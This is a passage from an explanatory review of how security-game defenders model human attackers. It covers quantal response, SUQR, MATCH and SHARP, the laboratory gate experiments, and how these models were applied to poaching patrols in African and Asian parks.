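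To see how much this matters, Rahman and colleagues simulated attacks on their two decoy-defended networks, which had 8 and 16 machines and weaknesses taken from public records of real software flaws. They scored the flaws under an older and a newer version of a standard severity scale, giving four games. For each game, they computed the defender's best strategy under six assumed values of λ and tested each strategy against attackers with six true values, so the assumed value was wrong in many of the tests. The quantal strategy beat the strong Stackelberg strategy in all 144 combinations.

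The quantal strategy's advantage depended on which machines were tied. On the larger network with the newer scores, attacks on the tied machines were almost equally damaging to the defender, so the quantal strategy gained only 0.03 to 0.49 points, on a payoff of around −77. With the older scores, the tie included much more damaging targets. The equilibrium strategy's payoff was only about −80, while the quantal strategy for λ = 2 achieved −65.5 when that λ was correct.

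The two strategies protected nearly the same machines. Rahman and colleagues had expected the quantal strategy to spread its decoys more widely, but it mostly didn't. Its advantage came from small differences in the probabilities.

They also report gains of 46% to 175% from a separate analysis of 25 configurations of the larger network, with varied costs and rewards. The quantal strategy did better in every one. The percentages are hard to interpret because a payoff has no natural zero. In the example game, moving from the equilibrium to the best quantal strategy improves the defender's payoff by 0.27, or 13%. Adding 2 to all of her payoffs would not change the game, but it would turn the same improvement into more than 200%. Rahman and colleagues describe the absolute margins as modest and stress how consistent the advantage was.

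In a tougher test, Rahman and colleagues ran the defender's strategy for λ = 2 against 18 simulated attackers who don't follow the logit formula. Some made normally distributed errors, and some accepted any target that was good enough. This quantal strategy beat the equilibrium strategy against twelve attackers, practically tied with it against two, and lost narrowly, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against four who concentrate on a single best target. One of its larger gains, 1.08 points, came against an attacker who resolved near-ties in the way that hurt the defender most.

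Every attacker in the study was simulated, so the results don't establish whether real attackers err in the ways assumed. Rahman and colleagues took their range of plausible λ values from laboratory games about physical security, not from hackers. They compared the quantal strategy only with the equilibrium and two simple baselines, and left out COBRA and MATCH, which were designed for the same problem of near-ties. Some of the benefit may therefore be available without any attacker model.

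## What laboratory experiments with human attackers found

Whether a defender should guard a target like C depends on how often real attackers would choose it. Between 2010 and 2013, researchers based mainly at the University of Southern California studied this with a computer game in which paid volunteers played the attacker. The λ of 0.76 and the SUQR weights in the earlier sections come from this game.

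### Eight gates and three guards

The player sees eight gates, like the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport, and knows that guards are protecting three of them. For each gate, the screen shows the points he wins if it is unguarded, the points he loses if it is guarded, and the probability of a guard. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the player wins 8 points at gate 1 if it is unguarded and loses 3 if it is guarded, and the probability of a guard is 0.59. The player picks one gate, and the computer then places the three guards at random using the displayed probabilities. In the versions from 2012 and 2013, he could also see what the guards' side could gain or lose.

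This gives a player all the information a perfectly rational attacker needs. The player could find the best gate in a minute or two with a pocket calculator, so one who picks another gate may not have had the patience to work it out.

Most players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Yang and colleagues accepted only workers with more than 100 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95%. They paid 50 cents plus one cent per point. On average, people who played 40 games took 28 minutes, or 42 seconds per game, and earned a bonus of $1.45. Players learned their results only at the end, so that a lucky or unlucky game would not affect the next choice.

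In 2012, Pita and colleagues raised the rate to 15 cents per point but paid each player for only a small sample of their games. They also added two trap games, in which one gate had the highest reward, the lightest penalty and only a 5% chance of a guard, and discarded the results of anyone who did not choose that gate. Nguyen and colleagues used similar traps in 2013.

### From choices to λ

The researchers estimated both λ and the SUQR weights by maximum likelihood. Suppose 100 people play the two-target example game at equal coverage, where A is worth 3 and B is worth 1, and 82 of them attack A. The log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability of these choices, is 82 ln q_A + 18 ln q_B, where q_A and q_B are the attack probabilities under the logit rule. It is −54.5 at λ = 0.3, −47.1 at λ = 0.76 and −108 at λ = 3. The estimate is 0.76 because the log-likelihood is highest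 there, and at that value the rule predicts that 82% of people attack A.

With more targets, let Nᵢ be the number of people who chose target i and N the number of people in total. The log-likelihood is then

ln L(λ) = λ Σᵢ NᵢUᵢ − N ln Σᵢ exp(λUᵢ)

The slope of this curve is N times the difference between the average expected payoff of the targets that people chose, which is 2.64 in the example, and the average that the logit rule predicts. The predicted average is 2 at λ = 0 and rises towards 3 as λ grows, so the curve peaks where the two averages are equal.

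The log-likelihood can have only one peak because the predicted average always rises with λ, as better targets take a larger share, so it passes 2.64 only once. Yang and colleagues prove this by showing that the second derivative equals −N times the variance of the payoffs under the predicted shares, and a variance is never negative. A program that climbs the curve from any starting point will therefore find the best λ. BRQR, which searches for the defender's best coverage against quantal response, has no such guarantee.

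The same argument applies to SUQR. At the best-fitting weights, the predicted averages of coverage, reward and penalty match the averages at the gates people chose, and the curve again has a single peak.

Maximum likelihood gives no useful estimate of λ in two cases. If every player picks the best gate, the likelihood keeps rising with λ and never peaks. If all the gates have the same expected payoff, λ doesn't affect the predictions, so the likelihood is flat. A single peak doesn't show that the model is good, since even a badly wrong model can have a best λ.

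### Quantal response against its first rivals

Pita and colleagues ran an early version of the game, with doors and pirates, for their 2010 paper on COBRA, a robust method that accounts for any choice close to the attacker's best. In the main experiment, 178 engineering students started with $8, won or lost 15 cents per point, and finished with $13.09 on average. Some saw the exact guarding probabilities, others saw where the guards had stood in 20 rounds or in five, and the rest saw no rounds.

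COBRA usually did better than the strong Stackelberg equilibrium strategy. In the first of four payoff structures (sets of rewards and penalties for the eight doors), when participants saw the exact probabilities, one version of COBRA earned the defender an average of −0.33, compared with −2.19 for the equilibrium strategy. But in the third structure, also with exact probabilities, the equilibrium strategy beat every other strategy in the main comparison by a statistically significant margin.

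The version that earned −0.33 won even though its settings were meant for players who had seen only five rounds. It therefore assumed that players would think the guards were spread more evenly than they were, but these players had the true figures in front of them. A strategy can evidently do well even when its assumption about the attacker looks wrong, so winning doesn't prove that its attacker model is right.

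Yang and colleagues got their λ of 0.76 from the data in that paper, and a second value of 0.55 from the 35 games they also used to fit prospect theory. In the main test, new online workers played against ten defender strategies in each of seven payoff structures, usually with 80 to 90 people per game. Three of the strategies used quantal response. Two of these used the two values of λ, and the third added the pull towards the least-guarded gate. The table shows in how many payoff structures all three significantly beat each rival. Yang and colleagues counted results as significant up to the 10% level.

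| Rival strategy | Structures where all three quantal strategies did better |
|---|---|
| Worst-case play | 7 |
| Strong Stackelberg equilibrium | 6 |
| COBRA | 5 |
| Prospect theory, usual values | 7 |
| Prospect theory, fitted values | 6 |
| Robust prospect theory, usual values | 4 |
| Robust prospect theory, fitted values | 6 |

The robust prospect theory strategies allow for an attack on any gate whose score is close to the highest, as COBRA does with expected payoffs. They generally did better than the plain versions, which relied too heavily on predicting a single gate.

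COBRA did poorly at the gates it barely guarded. In the second payoff structure, an attacker gained only 1 point for a successful attack on gate 6 and lost 10 for a failed one, so COBRA left the gate practically unguarded. About one player in ten attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points each time an attack succeeded.

### One payoff structure up close

Yang and colleagues published the coverages and every player's choices, so we can see what players did at each gate. The table shows their first payoff structure under two of the ten strategies. The quantal response predictions are for worst-case coverage and use λ = 0.55.

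| Gate | Reward | Penalty | Equilibrium coverage | Players who chose it | Worst-case coverage | Quantal response prediction | Players who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −7 | 0.49 | 17% | 0.74 | 0% | 6% |
| 2 | 8 | −4 | 0.53 | 6% | 0.59 | 3% | 3% |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 0.15 | 7% | 0.24 | 3% | 2% |
| 4 | 7 | −8 | 0.36 | 1% | 0.06 | 49% | 50% |
| 5 | 6 | −4 | 0.44 | 5% | 0.52 | 3% | 0% |
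| 6 | 7 | −2 | 0.59 | 23% | 0.34 | 15% | 28% |
| 7 | 8 | −9 | 0.37 | 5% | 0.18 | 26% | 10% |
| 8 | 2 | −3 | 0.07 | 36% | 0.32 | 2% | 0% |

At the equilibrium coverage, attacking any of the eight gates has an expected value of about 1.65 points. Quantal response therefore predicts that about 12.5% of players will choose each gate, whatever λ is. But 36% chose gate 8, which had a reward of only 2 points but was almost never guarded, and 1% chose gate 4. With 86 players, chance can't plausibly explain such an uneven split.

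The equilibrium calculation assumes that the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour and picks gate 6, which would give her about 2.7. The players' actual choices gave her −1.6, mostly because of the attacks on gate 8. On the same gates, COBRA gave her about −0.4, worst-case play about −0.5, and the quantal response strategy with λ = 0.76 about 0.2.

Quantal response does much better under worst-case coverage, where the gates range in value from −2.6 to 6.1. It predicts that 49% of players will choose gate 4, and 50% did. Its clearest mistake is at gates 6 and 7. Gate 7 has the higher expected payoff, but almost three times as many players chose gate 6, probably because they could lose 9 points at gate 7 and only 2 at gate 6.

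Players also seemed to avoid heavy penalties at the equilibrium coverage, where gate 6 was the second most popular choice despite being the most heavily guarded. For this coverage, SUQR with its first published weights predicts 46% for gate 8, which is roughly right, but only 2% for gate 6. Prospect theory with the usual parameter values ranks the gates better, giving its two highest scores to gates 8 and 6, the two that players chose most. However, it predicts that everyone will choose gate 8, so it gets 64% of the choices wrong. Putting its scores into the logit rule might have worked well in this game, but Yang and colleagues did not test that combination.

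### Predicting the favourite and predicting the spread

Yang and colleagues measured accuracy over all 70 games in three ways, and the table gives the first two. The first was the number of players who did not choose the gate that a model rated most likely. The second was the distance between the predicted and actual shares, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared errors at each gate. The third was based on the probability that a model gave to each player's actual choice, and quantal response and perfect rationality barely differed on it.

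| Attacker model | Choices it missed | Distance from the actual shares |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67% | 0.76 |
| Prospect theory, either set of values | 71% | 0.81 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | 67% | 0.23 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.55 | 67% | 0.22 |
| Quantal response with a pull towards the least-guarded gate | 65% | 0.21 |

By the first measure, quantal response can't improve on perfect rationality, because the gate to which it assigns the highest probability is always the one with the highest expected payoff, which is also the perfectly rational attacker's choice. Both models get two choices out of three wrong. Picking one of eight gates at random would be wrong 87.5% of the time, so expected payoff helps the defender predict where people will attack, but not very much.

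The advantage of quantal response is that it better predicts how attackers' choices spread over the gates. This matters more to the defender than predicting the most popular gate, because her payoff is an average over all the attacks, including those on gates that few people choose.

The second measure makes quantal response look somewhat better than it is. A model that puts everyone at one gate can score well only if nearly everyone chooses that gate, which seldom happens. A fairer comparison would be with an even split of 12.5% per gate, which Yang and colleagues left out. In the first payoff structure, an even split is 0.47 away from the actual shares under worst-case coverage, while quantal response is 0.21 away and the perfectly rational attacker 0.59. Under equilibrium coverage, quantal response predicts a nearly even split, and both are 0.32 away. Quantal response therefore improves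 on an even split when the gates differ in value, but hardly at all when their values are equal.

These accuracy figures come from people whose choices were not used to fit the models, but who played the same seven payoff structures used in the fitting. This makes the test easier than predicting choices in unfamiliar games.

### MATCH wins without predicting anyone

In their 2012 paper, Pita and colleagues compared BRQR with MATCH, the robust method that limits the defender's loss from each attacker mistake. They thought earlier experiments had used too few payoff structures to be representative. They took four structures from Yang and colleagues' earlier work and added 100 new ones, chosen so that the two strategies ranged from nearly identical to very different. 363 people played a total of 8,823 games.

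In the four older structures, MATCH did significantly better than BRQR in two, and the other two showed no significant difference. In the 100 new structures, MATCH won 42, BRQR won six and 52 were undecided. If undecided results count as equal performance, MATCH was at least as good as BRQR in 98 of the 104 structures, or 94%.

That is a generous way to count draws, because only 25 to 42 people played each of the new structures, and a draw may mean there were too few players to detect a difference. The 42 wins against six are better evidence. At the 5% level, about five in 100 comparisons between equally good strategies would look significant by chance, so some of BRQR's six wins may be due to chance.

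Pita and colleagues also checked whether quantal response described the choices, using a chi-squared test to determine whether the gap between predicted and actual counts was too large to be chance. The test rejected quantal response with λ = 0.75 in 83 of the 100 structures. In the other 17, BRQR beat MATCH three times, lost twice and drew twelve times, so BRQR was not reliably better even where the test did not reject quantal response.

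Pita and colleagues then tested whether 0.75 was the wrong value for λ. They picked 15 of the 42 structures that MATCH had won and estimated λ separately for each. The estimates ranged from 0.01, which is almost random choice, to 1.39. They then compared BRQR, using these new values, with MATCH on 41 new players. MATCH still did significantly better in eight structures, with no significant difference in the other seven, and the test now rejected quantal response in all 15.

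Pita and colleagues took all 15 structures in this second round from those where BRQR had lost, which put it at a disadvantage. These may well be the structures where expected payoff predicts attackers' choices worst. The results don't show how BRQR would perform with a fitted λ in an ordinary game.

Still, the range of estimates is hard to reconcile with λ being a trait of the players. Pita and colleagues conclude that a defender would need a new estimate for every setting. Alternatively, expected payoff may be the wrong quantity to multiply by λ. Suppose players mostly look for lightly guarded gates. Most of them will choose the gate with the highest expected payoff when it is lightly guarded, which produces a high λ, and avoid it when it is well guarded, which produces a low one. Someone fitting quantal response would conclude that the players were rational in one game and confused in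 the other, even though they followed the same rule in both.

### Weighted cues and a rematch

Nguyen and colleagues designed SUQR partly in response to this defeat. They tested it on 100 payoff structures from Pita and colleagues' experiment, using weights estimated from ten games. The chi-squared test accepted the three-weight version in 51% of the structures, the five-weight version in 44%, and ordinary quantal response with λ = 0.76 in 8%.

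The 8% is puzzling, because Pita and colleagues found 17% with almost the same λ, and neither paper explains the difference. The test is also crude here, because it works best with at least five expected choices per gate, and about 35 players spread over eight gates average just over four. The gap between 8% and 51% is large enough to be meaningful despite these problems. But a correct model would pass a test at the 5% level about 95% of the time, so SUQR is still some way from being correct.

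The new comparison of SUQR and MATCH used 22 payoff structures and at least 45 online workers per game. Nguyen and colleagues computed the defender's best coverage against an attacker who follows SUQR and compared it with MATCH. They then improved MATCH in two ways. One replaced the attacker's expected payoff with his SUQR score, and the other used SUQR's predictions to choose a better β, which sets how much the defender will lose for each point the attacker gives up. Later experiments used intelligence experts as players, or a larger game with 24 gates and nine guards. The whole study had 547 participants and 11,102 games.

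| Players and game | Rival strategy | SUQR strategy better | No significant difference | Rival better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | MATCH, β = 1 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online workers, 8 gates | MATCH with SUQR scores | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Online workers, 8 gates | MATCH with chosen β | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Online workers, 8 gates | MATCH with both | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | Strong Stackelberg equilibrium | 19 | 3 | 0 |
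| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | MATCH, β = 1 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates | MATCH, β = 1 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, new weights | MATCH, β = 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Nguyen and colleagues take the 13 to 1 result as proof that modelling the attacker is worthwhile, and it does convincingly reverse the earlier result. But against the fully improved MATCH, which also uses SUQR, the score is only 5 to 3, with 14 of the 22 games undecided. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from knowing what makes a target attractive to people. Whether the defender then plans for the predicted spread of attacks or puts limits on her losses matters much less.

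In the larger game, the SUQR strategy did better when its weights were estimated from that game's own data. With weights estimated from the eight-gate game, it beat MATCH 8 to 3. After Nguyen and colleagues re-estimated the weights from 388 choices in the larger game, it won 11 to 1. A few hundred choices is a modest amount of data for an online experiment, but a lot for an agency that sees a few attacks a year.

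### Do experts choose better?

A common objection to these experiments is that online workers are nothing like terrorists or smugglers. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recruited 27 current and former members of an elite unit of the Israeli Intelligence Corps. These experts played the same 22 payoff structures against defender strategies based on the online workers' weights.

The experts chose somewhat better than the online workers. Their fitted λ was 0.91, against 0.77 for the workers in the same structures. The experts' choices had the higher average expected payoff in 34 of 44 games, and the difference was significant in nine of those. The workers did significantly better in one game.

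The two values of λ predict similar choices. If one of two gates is worth 2 points more than the other, 82% of people would choose the better gate at a λ of 0.77 and 86% at a λ of 0.91. Nguyen and colleagues give no margin of error for either estimate. A defender who treated the experts as perfectly rational would also have done worse, since the SUQR strategy had a higher average than the equilibrium strategy in all 22 structures.

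The borrowed weights gave the defender much less of an advantage over MATCH. The SUQR strategy had the higher average in only 11 of the 22 structures, as expected by chance, and it was significantly better in just 6 and significantly worse in 3. The experts' own weights might have helped, but Nguyen and colleagues had too little access to the experts to try them.

Intelligence officers are also imperfect stand-ins for attackers. They may be more used to probabilities than most criminals, and they had no more at stake in the game than anyone else. But their results weaken the argument that only bored online workers make noisy choices.

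A comparison of nine attacker models, using three experiments with over 1,000 players and more than 25,000 games, produced broadly similar results. Players tended to favor targets with higher expected payoffs, but they avoided heavily guarded targets even when those offered a high reward or expected payoff. In two of the three experiments, their choices also depended on the defender's payoffs, even after accounting for their own. The five-weight version of SUQR may therefore have captured a real effect, even though the extra weights didn't improve its predictions.

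### When the player has to watch the guards

In all the results since Yang and colleagues' test, the screen showed players the probability of a guard. In *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games*, Pita, Yang and colleagues (2011) withheld these probabilities. Players had to estimate them after seeing only which three gates the guards had protected in each of five earlier rounds.

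Their choices looked far more random. Fitting the model to the true coverage gave a λ of only 0.12, at which just 56% of people would choose the better of two gates that differ by 2 points. The estimate rose to 0.25 at most when the model allowed for anchoring, the tendency to assume that the guards are spread evenly.

The λ in these data reflects both errors of choice and bad luck in what players happened to see, so a low λ doesn't mean that the players chose badly. If a gate has a guard half the time, a player has a 19% chance of seeing a guard there at most once in five rounds. He would then have good reason to think the gate is lightly protected. Even a perfectly rational attacker with the same evidence would often choose a gate that is not the best one.

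The distinction matters for the defender. In the experiment, BRQR with λ = 0.12 assumed that attackers hardly respond to coverage, so it protected the gates where the defender would lose most and neglected the rest. In the fourth payoff structure, this left a gate with a reward of 9 with only 15% coverage. Half of the 18 players attacked that gate, having seen enough of the guards to notice the weakness.

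The groups in this study were small, with 33 players in the first experiment and 18 or 19 per structure in the second, and no difference between strategies was significant. Adding anchoring to BRQR improved the defender's average in all four structures, which is encouraging but could be luck. The researchers also could not tell from these players' data how much observation would bring λ back up to the values seen with exact figures.

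### Stakes, screening and the choice of games

The estimates of λ differ even when players see the exact probabilities. The attacker's rewards and penalties in these games all lie between −10 and 10 points, so at least the units are comparable:

| Players | λ | Share choosing the better of two gates that differ by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the 2010 experiment | 0.76 | 82% |
| Online workers in Yang and colleagues' 35 games | 0.55 | 75% |
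| Online workers in Nguyen and colleagues' 22 structures | 0.77 | 82% |
| Intelligence experts in the same 22 structures | 0.91 | 86% |

Screening may explain part of the gap between the two groups of online workers. Nguyen and colleagues removed people who failed the trap games, while Yang and colleagues relied on workers' past approval rates. If 10% of a group click at random and the rest choose with λ = 0.76, the share picking the better gate in the last column falls from 82% to 79%, and the fitted λ drops to 0.66. A defender cannot screen out careless attackers, so she may want the estimate that includes them.

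Money is another difference. Yang and colleagues paid players one cent per point, so choosing a gate that was 2 points worse cost a player 2 cents, which is hardly enough reason to spend half a minute on arithmetic. Larger stakes might make people more careful, although Laury and Holt's lottery experiments suggest that they don't always. The gate games can't show whether larger stakes matter, because the studies that paid more per point also differed in their players, screening and payoffs.

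Losses were also mild. Players could lose part of a bonus, but Pita and colleagues did not ask anyone in the 2012 experiment to pay money back. A real attacker who meets a guard may go to prison or be killed. The choices between gates 6 and 7 suggest that heavy penalties deter people even at a cent per point. If so, real penalties could affect an attacker's decision much more than the fitted weight of 0.15 implies.

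Every player had to attack something, so the games measure which target people prefer once they have decided to attack, not whether they can be deterred. Each player also saw a complete list of eight or 24 options, with the payoffs for each. Real attackers have to find their options first, and quantal response has no term for the chance that they overlook the best one or invent one that the defender never listed.

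The researchers deliberately picked payoff structures where the strategies they were comparing differed. Yang and colleagues generated 1,000 structures at random, discarded about three-quarters because the strategies were too alike, and chose four from the rest. Nguyen and colleagues took 11 structures where the strategies differed most and 11 where the difference was in the middle of the range. This is sensible when the number of players is limited, since researchers would learn nothing from testing two nearly identical strategies. But a record such as 13 wins in 22 therefore doesn't estimate how often a defender would gain from switching strategies in a game she actually faces. In Pita and colleagues' four older structures, MATCH and BRQR never differed by more than 12.6 percentage points of coverage at any gate, and in two of the four, the players' choices didn't show which was better.

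## Repeated attacks and the evidence from poaching

In the main gate games, players learned their results only at the end, so nobody could change tactics after a loss. Poachers can, because they return to the same park season after season and find out which of their snares caught an animal and which disappeared. Rangers also change their patrols as they learn where the snares are. A model fitted to one round of poaching therefore has to predict the next, when both the patrols and the poachers' experience have changed.

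### A poaching game in five rounds

For *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) built an online game to study repeated attacks. The map shows part of a park as a grid of 25 cells, and nine rangers guard one cell each. The player is a poacher trying to snare a hippopotamus. For each cell, the player sees the coverage, the penalty if a ranger is there, and the reward, which rises with the number of animals and falls with walking distance. The defender's loss depends only on the number of animals, so the game is not zero-sum.

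Each group of players faced one method of planning patrols for five rounds. There was no data at the start, so the first round's patrols were always planned for the worst case. After each round, the researchers fitted the method's attacker model to the group's choices, computed new coverage and invited the same people back. They used four maps, which spread 96 animals over the cells differently.

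Getting people to return was the main difficulty. Five rounds took 2.3 weeks on average. Players earned 50 cents per round, a $2.50 bonus for finishing and extra money for good results, and averaged $7.60 in total. Between 42 and 49 people started in each group, and about 38 finished.

### Poachers who seem to like guards

Kar and colleagues first fitted SUQR, which uses a weighted sum of coverage, reward and penalty, to the first-round choices of 48 people playing poachers. The players avoided the most heavily guarded cells and chose ones with low to moderate coverage. But the fitted weight on coverage was positive (2.876 on one map and 1.435 on another) and the weight on reward was negative (−0.186 and −0.21), which would mean that players preferred cells with more rangers and smaller rewards.

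Kar and colleagues prove that when attackers put a positive weight on coverage, the defender's best strategy is to guard some cells all the time and never guard the rest, rather than randomise. Extra coverage at a cell attracts more attackers and also catches more of those who come, so the benefit of adding coverage grows as coverage rises.

If the defender believes that attackers in the two-target example game have a coverage weight of 2.876, with the other weights at their first published values, her best plan is to post the guard permanently at A. The model predicts that 99% of attackers will attack A despite the guard, which would give her an expected payoff of 0.95. If an attacker prefers unguarded targets, he will attack B and she will get −3.

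Kar and colleagues blame SUQR's assumption that people read probabilities correctly. When they transformed coverage in SUQR's sum with an S-shaped weighting curve, like the one in the metro study, the fitted weight on coverage turned negative.

The wrong sign may have a simpler cause. Worst-case play generally puts more guards where there are more animals, so coverage and reward rose together across much of the map. Players who chose cells with a fair number of animals were therefore also choosing cells with some guards. Fitting a model to such data can easily attribute the animals' appeal to coverage, and the negative weight on reward suggests that this happened. The S-shaped curve may have helped because it is nearly flat at low coverage, so the model has to explain choices there by the number of animals. The curve's success therefore doesn't show that players misjudged the probabilities.

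The reward formula also described players' preferences poorly. When Kar and colleagues entered animals and distance as separate features, the squared prediction error fell from 0.197 to 0.103 on one map and from 0.207 to 0.114 on the other.

### Adjusting for success and failure

Players also learned from their results. On average, 75% of those who succeeded in one round attacked a similar cell in the next, compared with 52% of those who failed. Some of that gap may not be learning, because successful players had more often picked lightly guarded cells, which people may return to regardless of the result.

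Kar and colleagues built both the curve and this learning into a model called SHARP. It treats cells with the same coverage, animals, penalty and distance as one type, and works as follows:

1. For each type, count the successful and failed attacks in a round, and divide the difference by the total. Six successes and two failures give 0.5.
2. Average these figures over all rounds so far. The result, A, lies between −1 and 1 and measures how well that type of cell has paid off.
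3. If players have not yet faced a type, estimate its figure from the five most similar types, giving closer ones more weight.
4. Adjust the cell's score for this experience.

The adjusted score is

score = (1 − dA)(w₁f(x) + w₄D) + (1 + dA)(w₂φ + w₃P)

Here f(x) is the coverage after the S-shaped distortion, D is the distance, φ is the number of animals and P is the penalty. If attacks on a type of cell have succeeded, the model gives less weight to its coverage and distance and more weight to its animals. The number d limits this adjustment while the defender has few observations. It is 0.25 after the first round and rises to 1 after the fourth.

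Kar and colleagues give the example of a cell with two animals, coverage of 0.25, a penalty of −1 and a distance of 4. If every attack on that type of cell succeeded in the first round, A is 1, and the score rises from about −0.3 to just over 0.8. This roughly triples the cell's weight in the logit rule. The defender can still compute the coverage with PASAQ, the approximation method developed for quantal response.

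The weight on the penalty looks unreliable. It was 0.3 in both plain SUQR fits and −0.3 in both sets of weights that the paper gives for the new model, so the data probably did not determine it.

### Results over five rounds

In the second round, the first to use fitted models, every fitted model except SHARP did significantly worse than worst-case play. On the second map, for example, SUQR with the S-shaped curve earned the defender −5.26, compared with −0.18 for worst-case play and −0.10 for SHARP.

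On the first map, SUQR beat worst-case play from the third round on, but it needed all five rounds to make up for its early loss. The Bayesian version, which gives attackers different weights, did worst over all rounds on both maps where the researchers tested it. The anti-poaching software PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) originally used this version. Kar and colleagues report that SHARP did significantly better than all the other methods throughout.

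Early losses matter more in a park than in a game because a round in a park can last months, and rangers who see poor results may stop following the software's advice.

Kar and colleagues argue that the fitted models failed because players had seen too few levels of coverage, not because the data contained too few choices. SUQR improved in the later rounds, after the changing patrols had exposed players to a wider range of coverage. This agrees with Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that many attacks against a few levels of coverage are not enough to fit a model well.

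It is harder to say how much each part of SHARP contributed. With d fixed at 1, so that it applied its full adjustment from the start, SHARP still beat SUQR on the first map but did worse than the complete version. Each method learned from its own group of about 38 people, so some of the difference between methods may come from who was in each group. In the second round on the second map, SHARP beat worst-case play, which needs no data, by only 0.08.

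An extended version of the study, *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), adds a test at Bukit Barisan Selatan National Park in Indonesia, with wildlife security experts playing the attackers. SHARP again outperformed the other models. The experts know much more about poaching than online workers do, but their job is to prevent it, and they were not risking arrest.

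The extended study also tested two other models of the players' behavior. One was reinforcement learning, in which people become more likely to repeat whatever has paid off. It performed poorly compared with SHARP, even though both models take past results into account. The other followed prospect theory more closely by multiplying the value of each outcome by its distorted probability. It produced the same S-shaped curve but predicted choices less accurately than the weighted sum.

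### Poaching records from Uganda

Data on real poachers are much messier. Sinha and colleagues used ranger records from 2012 for Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, and divided the park into 2,423 cells of one square kilometre. The 40,611 observations included 655 attacks by poachers. Rangers had recorded where they went but not the probability that they would patrol each cell, so the researchers had to estimate this coverage.

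They compared three models: standard SUQR; the general form, in which each cell has its own constant; and a nonparametric model, which assumes no particular formula. The nonparametric model requires only that a small change in coverage changes a cell's score only slightly. The fitting method estimates the most likely scores at each coverage level in the data, then joins these points as smoothly as possible.

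The table shows how well each model predicted the number of attacks on each cell. The error is the difference in log-likelihood between the predicted and actual attack probabilities. Sinha and colleagues repeated the test on 100 random splits of the data, and these figures are close to the worst of the 100. The last column expresses the error as the factor by which the predicted probability of an attack was too low, taken as a geometric mean.

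| Model | Error | Predicted probability too small by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SUQR | 2.90 | 18 |
| SUQR with a constant for each cell | 2.47 | 12 |
| Nonparametric model | 2.15 | 9 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that poachers may behave in more complicated ways than SUQR can capture. But SUQR did better than the nonparametric model when the researchers fitted the models to data from 11 coverages in Kar and colleagues' game and tested them on five others. So the nonparametric model's success in the park may come mostly from treating each cell separately, which helps if poachers keep returning to the same places. If so, its success does not show that it can predict what poachers do when patrols change.

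Sinha and colleagues also worked out how many attacks a defender needs to see before trusting a fitted model. Their bound for SUQR with a constant for each target grows roughly as T log T, where T is the number of targets. Going from 8 to 24 targets multiplies the bound by a little under five. For the nonparametric model, the bound contains the term T^(T+1), which the same increase in targets multiplies by more than 10²⁶. These are worst-case guarantees, and the park results show that the nonparametric model can do well with far less data.

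More data from the same park would improve predictions only slowly. In a simpler task, predicting only whether a cell would be attacked, SUQR's error fell from 2.81 with a quarter of the data to 1.8 with all of it. Sinha and colleagues say the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of attacks, and estimate that two more years of records would reduce it to 1.64. Under that rule, quadrupling the data should have halved the error, but it fell by only about a third. Some of the error therefore probably comes from the model or from faulty records, and more years of the same data would not remove that part.

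### Snares that nobody finds

The biggest fault in the records is that they contain only the attacks rangers found. Suppose poachers set ten snares in each of two cells. Rangers search the first cell thoroughly and find five, but walk through the second quickly and find one. An analyst who assumes the rangers found every snare will conclude that the first cell attracts five times as much poaching. Since that cell also has more patrols, a model fitted to these records may again give coverage a positive weight.

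*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes how later versions of PAWS dealt with the fact that rangers miss some snares. A model called CAPTURE treats poaching and its detection as separate steps, so a cell without finds may still contain snares. Its successor, INTERCEPT, combines many decision trees, which classify cells through a series of yes-or-no questions. It ignores imperfect detection, yet it ran faster and performed better than CAPTURE. One possible reason for the better performance is that researchers can check predictions only against snares that rangers found, so a model may get no credit for correctly predicting hidden ones.

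A later model, iWare-E, accounts for how far rangers patrolled. If rangers find a snare, poachers have certainly been there, but finding none is weak evidence of their absence when the patrol covered only a few hundred metres. The program therefore trains several classifiers, each of which keeps all the finds but discards the "no poaching" records below a different patrol distance. The choice of which negative records to keep matters a great deal because they make up as much as 99.6% of these datasets.

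By this stage, the model mostly no longer represents an attacker who compares payoffs. It uses features such as rivers, roads, villages and animal density to produce a risk map, which predicts where rangers would find signs of poaching in the next three months. Its only information about the rangers is how much they patrolled each cell in the previous period. As with any model fitted to data from past patrols, its predictions may fail when the defender moves her rangers.

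Rangers have tested these predictions in the field. The first test, of INTERCEPT, lasted a month in Queen Elizabeth National Park and had no control group. The next compared high-risk and low-risk areas, but only 9% were rated high-risk. Xu and colleagues then used three risk levels in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. Rangers detected attacks in 38 cells at Murchison Falls and removed more than 1,000 snares from Srepok in one month.

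Such totals depend heavily on how many rangers went out and how hard they looked. The better test is whether rangers found more in the cells rated high-risk than in the others, and Xu and colleagues say the results confirmed the model's promise. They also estimate that accounting for uncertainty in the predictions when planning patrols would increase snare detection by 30% on average.

### Do patrols deter poachers or move them?

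Every attacker model in a security game assumes that guards influence where attacks happen. In *Game Theory on the Ground* (2020), Xu, Perrault and colleagues looked for this influence in patrol records from the Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls parks between 2010 and 2016.

Poachers in Queen Elizabeth had little chance to observe the coverage directly, and were much more likely to notice a missing snare than to meet the person who took it. Of 89,491 patrol observations, 2,063 were of poaching. Rangers saw the poachers in only 111 of those, and 54 of these encounters led to arrests or fines.

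Xu and colleagues modelled the log-odds that rangers detect poaching in cell i as

aᵢ + β × current patrol effort + γ × past patrol effort

The constant aᵢ is the cell's general attractiveness. The term for current effort is necessary because rangers who search more also find more. If patrols deter poachers, γ should be negative.

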